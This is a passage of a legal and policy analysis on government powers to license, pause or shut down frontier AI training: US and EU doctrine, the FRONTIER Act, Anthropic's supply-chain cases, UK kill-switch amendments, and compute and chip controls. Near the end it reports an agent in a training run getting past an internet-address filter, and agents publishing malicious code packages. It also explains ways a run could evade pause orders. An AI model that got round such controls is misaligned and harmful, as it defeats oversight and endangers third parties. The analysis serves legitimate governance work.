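Only the European power is in force. The American bills tend to assign the power to a body based on the danger that most worries their sponsors, but a single model can pose several dangers. If the example model were good at both hacking and designing pathogens, the NSA could confidently judge only its hacking ability. Congress could let several agencies test the model and give one of them the power to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly do this by requiring Homeland Security to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before it issues an order, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

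An independent commission, which ControlAI favours, would be less exposed to pressure from the White House. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court let the President dismiss the head of the consumer finance bureau at will, and it has since questioned other limits on dismissal. A statute that relies on independent commissioners to prevent favouritism should therefore also require published reasons and court review.

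Whichever of these bodies holds the power, the developer still makes the initial decision to release a model, unless the law requires approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the FRONTIER Act for leaving that decision to developers, because AI companies have a strong incentive to release risky systems.

### Whether Congress has clearly granted the power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson added that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when it conflicts with Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has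 been silent.

A President who ordered the example run to stop without relying on a statute would be interfering with private production at home, as Truman did. Truman's position was weaker in one respect, because Congress had considered and rejected in 1947 a power to seize factories, whereas it has so far neither granted nor clearly refused a power to pause training. If Congress passed section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a President who bypassed that section's exclusive procedure would be in Jackson's weakest category.

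More often, officials rely on an old statute written for another purpose. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authority from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a national eviction moratorium that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based on a 1944 law, which permits measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected a plan that relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

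The government could argue that the major questions doctrine should not apply to frontier AI because it concerns national security, where Justice Brett Kavanaugh has said the doctrine should not normally apply. That argument is stronger for weights sent abroad than for a training run inside the United States. Refusing the example developer a licence under an old export or procurement law would probably fail, since the same reading would let officials license the whole industry. A 45-day pause of one run would affect less money, but it would also depend on a power that could stop every run. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it is a serious problem for officials to use legal authorities not designed for frontier AI without giving the company due process, and that Congress should fix it soon.

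Under the nondelegation doctrine, even a clear statute must give the officials who apply it an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. It has even accepted the "public interest" as a standard for granting broadcasting licences. The FRONTIER Act's numerical definition of catastrophic risk is far more specific, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail.

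Giving power to private verifiers requires more care, because Congress generally cannot let a private body make binding decisions without an agency's supervision. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an order, which makes the arrangement easier to defend.

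### When the government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards. The Court allowed the government to end George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing because the decision rested mainly on medical records, he could reply in writing beforehand, and he could have a full hearing afterwards.

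The suspension in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) is closer to a pause order. A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing, but he was entitled to one within 30 days of asking and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously accepted the delay because the public had a strong interest in sound banks and the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless.

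A developer paused under section 8 would get a decision within 30 days of requesting a hearing, a third of the time allowed in *Mallen*. But the FDIC relied on a grand jury's finding in that case, whereas the Commerce Secretary could rely on the department's own preliminary view. A verifier's referral would provide an outside check similar to the grand jury's, but only for very large developers. Early review by a judge would provide one for other developers.

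A short order can also create problems if it ends before anyone reviews it. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court allowed the suspension to begin without a full hearing but found the law unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Section 8 provides a hearing within the 45 days. It also lets the Secretary decide the outcome, which is probably constitutional because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Court let a medical board investigate a doctor and then judge his case.

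Due process protects only what someone already has or is entitled to, and under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), hoping for a benefit is not enough. A developer refused a licence could claim a property interest and demand a fair procedure if the statute guaranteed a licence to any developer that met the listed conditions. Its claim would be much weaker if officials could refuse for any reason they thought important.

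### Whether a halt takes the developer's property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on temporary halts is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to keep the lake clear. Landowners argued that any total ban on use, even a temporary one, requires compensation, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Courts must instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

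A 45-day pause is less than a twentieth as long as the Tahoe moratoria. It would cost the developer $216 million in rent, but the developer could lease the chips to someone else and would keep the model. A court would therefore be unlikely to order compensation. *Tahoe-Sierra* suggested, however, that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism. Under section 8, a pause would pass one year during the third renewal of the final order, which would strengthen the developer's claim.

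A developer refused a licence would have little chance of compensation. In *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes* (1985), the Supreme Court held that requiring a permit is not itself a taking, and that a refusal can be a taking only if it leaves the owner with no economically viable use of the property. A developer without a licence could still use its chips for smaller models.

Weights are harder to classify. The Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so the government might have to pay if it took the example model for its own use. It would find it easier to justify not paying if it ordered a dangerous model deleted. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia destroy cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards from disease, without compensating the cedars' owners for the value of the trees.

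### Whether training or releasing a model is speech

If a model's weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them may be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts are particularly suspicious of such rules. The closest precedent began in the 1990s, when the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that source code was protected expression and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the larger panel never decided it.

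The panel emphasised that programmers read and discuss source code. Nobody can read a trillion parameters that way, so weights look more like a machine. A developer could reply that weights let other researchers study and adapt its work, and that a model's answers are in words. Other appeals courts have accepted that computer code is speech but allowed more regulation of what the code does. Under that approach, a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into networks would be easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

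Training is further from publication, because in the example 100,000 chips multiply numbers inside a closed building and no message reaches the public. The developer could argue that training is a necessary step towards speech, as buying paper is for a newspaper. That argument would be strongest if officials chose which developers to stop based on what their models might output.

For films, the Supreme Court set out the required safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court ruled that a censor must prove that a film is not protected by the First Amendment, must within a short fixed period either license it or go to court, and must leave the final decision to a judge who rules promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned photographs that customs officers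 had seized as obscene, the Court read the customs law as requiring the government to go to court within 14 days and finish the case within 60 more.

Section 8 would fail this test if it applied, because the Secretary never has to go to court and ordinary review must wait for a final order. The section's exception for constitutional claims would still let the developer make a free-speech argument on the first day. That argument would be more likely to succeed against an order that stopped the developer from publishing weights than against one that stopped a closed training run.

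Courts would review a licence refusal less strictly if the reasons had nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for events in parks needed clear standards and court review, but not the *Freedman* safeguards, because it regulated crowds and safety. A training licence based on FLOP, isolation and security could qualify for the same treatment. A refusal because the model might explain how to culture a virus would depend on content, so the statute should let the developer get a quick decision from a judge.

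### Anthropic's two supply-chain cases

The year's most relevant litigation began as a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and directed his department to label it a supply-chain risk.

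The department designated the company under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. According to a filing by Anthropic (2026), the California court suspended one designation on 26 March, and an appeal followed.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access the model once the department had installed it. The court held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance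 to correct that mistake. It also found that several agencies had violated 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), which forbids agencies to issue orders that the law does not authorise.

Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim because the judge ruled that its passing references to procurement statutes and to Congress's control of spending did not show that the President had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A developer that challenges a presidential pause will therefore need to explain exactly which limit the President broke, even if no statute supports the order.

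The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

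Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority did not require hostile intent, and it attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. It found that the department had skipped the procedures the statute requires before a designation, but called the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

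The second designation therefore remains in force while a permanent injunction blocks the first, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Both cases concern the government as a customer, which can usually choose its suppliers. A court might be stricter with an order that stopped a company from working on its own model. But under the FRONTIER Act, appeals over pause orders would go to the D.C. Circuit, whose September ruling deferred heavily to a Secretary's judgement about national security. The same court's August ruling in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was more favourable to companies. According to the California order, that ruling requires the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let a company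 respond in writing before labelling it a security risk, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency.

The government's case for a 45-day pause would depend heavily on that urgency. The California court found no urgency in the risk that future versions of Claude might be faulty, because the department decided when to install them. A developer decides when its own training continues, so the government would have a better argument for acting first. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had already stopped at a hold point. In a dispute over a refused licence, the retaliation ruling would matter more. If an official cited the developer's "reputation" or "trustworthiness", the developer could argue that the real reason for the refusal was its criticism of the government.

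### The European test for requiring approval in advance

European courts ask whether a government needs to require approval at all. In *Analir* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish law that required ferry companies to get authorisation to serve the islands. It held that a country may restrict the freedom to provide services in this way only if doing so is necessary and proportionate. The criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance, to limit officials' discretion, and an applicant must be able to challenge a refusal. For the activities it covers, the EU's Services Directive of 2006 adds the question of whether an inspection afterwards would come too late to be effective.

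Inspecting the example run afterwards would be too late to prevent theft of the weights or an attack on someone's servers. That supports checking isolation and security before training starts, but not requiring proof that the finished model will be harmless. A refusal would probably pass the test if the data centre had broken a published rule against unmonitored internet connections, but probably not if the authority's reason was that it "lacked confidence" in the developer.

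This strict test applies mainly to national rules. When the EU itself legislates, judges usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business. A member state that wanted its own training licence would face a further obstacle, because the first recital of the AI Act opposes national restrictions on developing AI systems unless the Act authorises those restrictions.

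If the EU gave the Commission a clear power to pause training for 45 days, the Charter would normally entitle the developer to be heard first. But the Court of Justice has accepted surprise orders to freeze suspected terrorists' assets, because a warning would let them move the money. The Commission could make a similar argument if a warning would give a developer time to copy its weights elsewhere.

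The developer could challenge the pause in the EU's General Court within two months, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. To get a suspension, the developer would have to show a serious argument against the pause and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The court's ruling might therefore come too late to prevent the loss, so an AI law should set a deadline for the court to rule.

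### Which state laws a federal act would displace

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can displace state rules even where a company could obey both sets of rules. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules.

Republicans first tried to impose a general moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to displace state laws that "impose undue burdens".

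In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later they replaced it with the FRONTIER Act, which would displace fewer state laws but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States would keep general laws, protections for children, and rules on how people use AI.

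The sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States would also keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Capitol Releases reported that the narrower clause gained the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that without an end date the bill would restrict states permanently.

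Another supporter, in comments that Capitol Releases also published, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If state laws lost force the day the Act passed, a developer could finish two training runs like the one in the example before those requirements were due.

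On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that reverses the July approach. It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. It is unclear whether Obernolte will support the new version. The final text will have to define what makes one law more protective than another. New York's deadline for incident reports is clearly stricter than California's, but comparing an annual audit with continuous verification is much harder.

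A floor works well for duties that a company can fulfil at the same time. The developer in the example could satisfy every authority by reporting an escape to all of them within the shortest deadline. Permission to train is different, because one refusal is enough to stop a run. If several states each required a licence for any model offered to their residents, the strictest state could decide what a developer trained elsewhere. If the states required licences only for training on their own territory, the developer could rent chips in another state instead.

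An AI statute could divide these powers between the federal government and the states, as nuclear law does. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors, but it upheld California's moratorium on new plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. Under a similar AI statute, one federal body would decide whether a training run is safe enough to begin. States could still set stricter reporting duties and decide whether to accept a data centre's demands on their land, water and electricity.

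## Applying permissions and pauses to data centres and cloud computing

Either the developer or the compute provider can carry out an order to stop a training run. The provider controls the machines, keeps its own records and can refuse further service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. It compares this role to that of airlines, which verify passengers' identities and deny boarding to people who break the rules.

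### What a compute provider can know

Providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider could probably use these to recognise a large training run and measure its computation. The provider can't tell what kind of data the model is training on, or whether the developer has run a particular safety test, unless the customer shows it the code and data. In the example, the provider might notice traffic going to the open internet, but it couldn't read what the model was sending if the traffic was encrypted.

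The provider can tell from the rental contract that the job could exceed 10^26 FLOP. At their maximum speed, 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The example run will use only 40% of that, but the provider doesn't need to know this. Any contract for more than 28 million chip-hours on these chips would allow a run to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a law could express the provider's reporting duty in chip-hours.

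### Four duties a law could impose

| Duty | What the provider would do in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Establish who owns the developer before renting it 100,000 chips | Shell companies and resellers |
| Report large jobs | Tell the authority about the contract when it is signed | Customers can divide a job among providers |
| Check for a licence | Look up the developer's licence in an official register before allocating chips | The register must be accurate and up to date |
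| Obey a pause order | Halt the job and refuse to restart it | The developer may sue for breach of contract |

A provider should check only that a licence exists and covers the planned number of chips, because it has neither the information nor the independence to judge whether the developer deserved the licence. A statute should also protect a provider from being sued by its customer for obeying an order.

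The developer could easily evade a system that relied on reports from single providers. It could rent 24 million chip-hours from each of nine companies, and none of the contracts would reach 28 million. Providers would therefore also have to report somewhat smaller contracts so the authority could add them up.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers operating at frontier scale. Commerce had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting duty was based. The identity checks were also based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

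The US Commerce Department's interim export rule of November 2026 covers restricted chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, so the customer's identity also matters to providers outside the United States.

### How to halt a run

A clean stop takes minutes and has five steps:

1. Find every part of the job. Besides the main training program, other programs may be testing checkpoints, generating practice tasks or copying files.
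2. Save the state. To resume exactly where it stopped, the developer needs the weights and the running averages that the software uses to size each correction. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, this comes to 14 terabytes for the example model, which storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second would take in under two and a half minutes.
3. Halt the job and disable automatic restarts. Chips fail so often in large runs that the software usually restarts training without asking anyone.
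4. Secure the parameters. Staff lock the checkpoints, change the access keys and track down copies on other machines.
5. Confirm the stop. The site's electricity use and the traffic between its chips should both fall sharply.

If the model is attacking someone, the operator should first cut its network connection, though even that may not end the harm. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* describes how researchers traced more than 2,000 malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of code, to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Stopping the agents would not have removed the packages.

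If a provider cuts off the developer in the example without warning, it might destroy an hour of work, worth only $0.2 million, so a forced stop is an acceptable fallback. An order could give the developer 30 minutes to stop cleanly and then require the provider to cut it off.

It is harder to stop training without interrupting customers. Suppose the site has another 20,000 chips that run the developer's previous model for hospitals and shops. Training by text prediction is easy to distinguish from this service, because thousands of chips exchange corrections in step, day and night, while customer traffic rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning is much more similar to serving customers, since the chips spend much of their time generating answers. The law should therefore require developers to label their jobs and keep large training runs on separate machines. The provider could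 check the labels against its own data on power and traffic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and described it further in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, as the Press Trust of India reported.

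| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What fell outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August | Other kinds of training |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments |
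| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Less capable models |

These accounts come from the companies themselves, but they suggest that a developer can stop the riskiest work without shutting everything down, which supports partial orders. If an authority banned tool use for two weeks from day 40 of the example run, a developer that planned to introduce tools on day 76 would lose nothing.

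The September pause also shows how hard it is to draft such an order. OpenAI said it would stop "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". The words "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference (running a finished model). If they apply to all three, training on text prediction could continue, although the press reported a halt to training. A company can decide what its own promise means, but a government order should list the computing jobs that must stop.

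The August pause did not solve the problem either. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An authority should have someone try to break through the repaired controls before it lifts a pause.

### The British proposal for emergency shutdowns

In Britain, some MPs wanted to give ministers the power to turn off data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed this in new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, including Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members.

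A proposal recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer system and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister, hold regular exercises, and complete a review before reopening.

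The clause had gaps. It made neglecting these preparations an offence, but did not expressly do the same for ignoring the shutdown direction. It set no time limit on a shutdown. It also covered an emergency only if the AI system was available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. The minister therefore could not have used the power if the example model had escaped during training in a British data centre, because the model would not have had any users.

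The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June alongside many other proposed changes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote. The clause was not among them, and the Bill passed to the House of Lords without it.

There, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron tabled a stronger version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and set a maximum prison term of two years. It also covered emergencies caused by any AI system "operating from data centres", which would probably include a model in training. Kidron separately proposed requiring the AI Security Institute's approval before anyone could offer certain AI services in Britain, which would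 be a licence for release.

The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop others from developing or misusing them abroad. This is a good reason to expect little protection against foreign models, but a weaker reason to reject the power, because a British order could still stop a training run in a British data centre. In Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026), a British cloud company welcomed the idea but also wanted Britain to rely less on foreign technology.

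A better objection is that shutting down a whole building also cuts off its other customers, who may include hospitals and banks. The compulsory shutdown equipment would also be a target for attackers. In the June debate, one MP described Norway and Denmark discovering that hundreds of buses imported from China had kill switches. An attacker who took over the minister's shutdown channel could similarly disable British data centres.

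The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. However, it is still a power to investigate, which lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent (Miller, *Cyber security*). When MPs debated the Bill again in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover.

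### Authority over buildings and electricity

Controlling a data centre's land or power supply is different from controlling the computation inside. In early 2026, legislators in New York, Georgia and several other states introduced bills to pause new data centre construction. The usual concerns were electricity bills, water and noise. Such a moratorium would not affect the example run if it used an existing data centre, and a developer that needed a new one could go elsewhere. The Texas pause on grid approvals also applies to electricity connections, regardless of what a site's computers are used for.

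A construction halt can still slow AI development by limiting the supply of chips in working data centres. The effect is gradual and uneven, because companies that already have large sites can keep training while newcomers wait. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, existing sites would be four times as effective after an 18-month halt.

Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a particular training run. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their demand in a supply emergency. The law would cover the example's 140-megawatt site if it were new. But officials could use this authority only to protect the grid, and the site's backup generators might keep the chips running. Even if the chips stopped, the weights would still be on the disks, possibly with fewer working security systems.

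### Runs that one provider cannot stop

If the developer splits its chips equally between the United States and Norway, and an American order stops the US half on day 40, the developer can load the latest checkpoint in Norway and finish the remaining 50 days of work in about 100 days. So besides ordering the American provider to stop, the United States has to order the developer not to continue elsewhere, preferably with Norway's cooperation. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential for this reason, and they warn that American oversight might make foreign governments less willing to buy from American cloud companies.

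Spreading a run more widely is difficult because the chips need very fast connections, but researchers have found ways to synchronise the chips less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on several continents. The training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual approximation, about one five-thousandth of the example run's total. The methods have improved since, so a law that covers only large sites may become easier to evade.

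Many leading developers own their data centres, in which case no separate company can notice an undeclared training run or carry out an order that the developer ignores. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. The duties would then cover these developers, but no independent party would be checking compliance, so an authority would need its own inspectors or tamper-resistant meters at these sites. It could compare the results with the electricity company's records.

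Even a separate provider may not be neutral. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, also sells its own AI models. Reports on a customer's runs would show the timing and scale of its training, which would interest a competitor. The law should limit reports to the customer's identity, the site, the dates and the chip-hours, and bar the provider's own AI staff from seeing them.

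### Controls built into the chips

Chips that enforced limits themselves would reduce the need to trust either company. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, collect several proposals. In general terms, they would work like this:

- FLOP cap: the hardware stops when it reaches a set amount of computation.
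- Offline licensing: the chip works for a limited period and then needs a new code from the authority.
- Fixed set: the chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, unchanging group of other chips.
- Location check: a trusted server measures how quickly the chip replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres.

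If each code lasted a week, an authority could stop the example run within seven days by withholding the next code, even if the developer and the provider both refused to cooperate. A telephone call to a cooperative provider would stop it much faster.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need hardware changes. Location checks are closest to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. These checks can help detect smuggled chips, but they don't show what the chips are computing. To verify that, Heim and colleagues point to confidential computing, which shields a customer's data from the provider. With more research, it might let developers prove facts about a run, such as which safety tests they had carried out, without disclosing their code.

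Owners also have physical possession of their chips and years to look for ways around the controls. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited codes. Chips already installed would lack the new hardware features, so for several years an authority would still depend on inspectors and on the companies that run the data centres.
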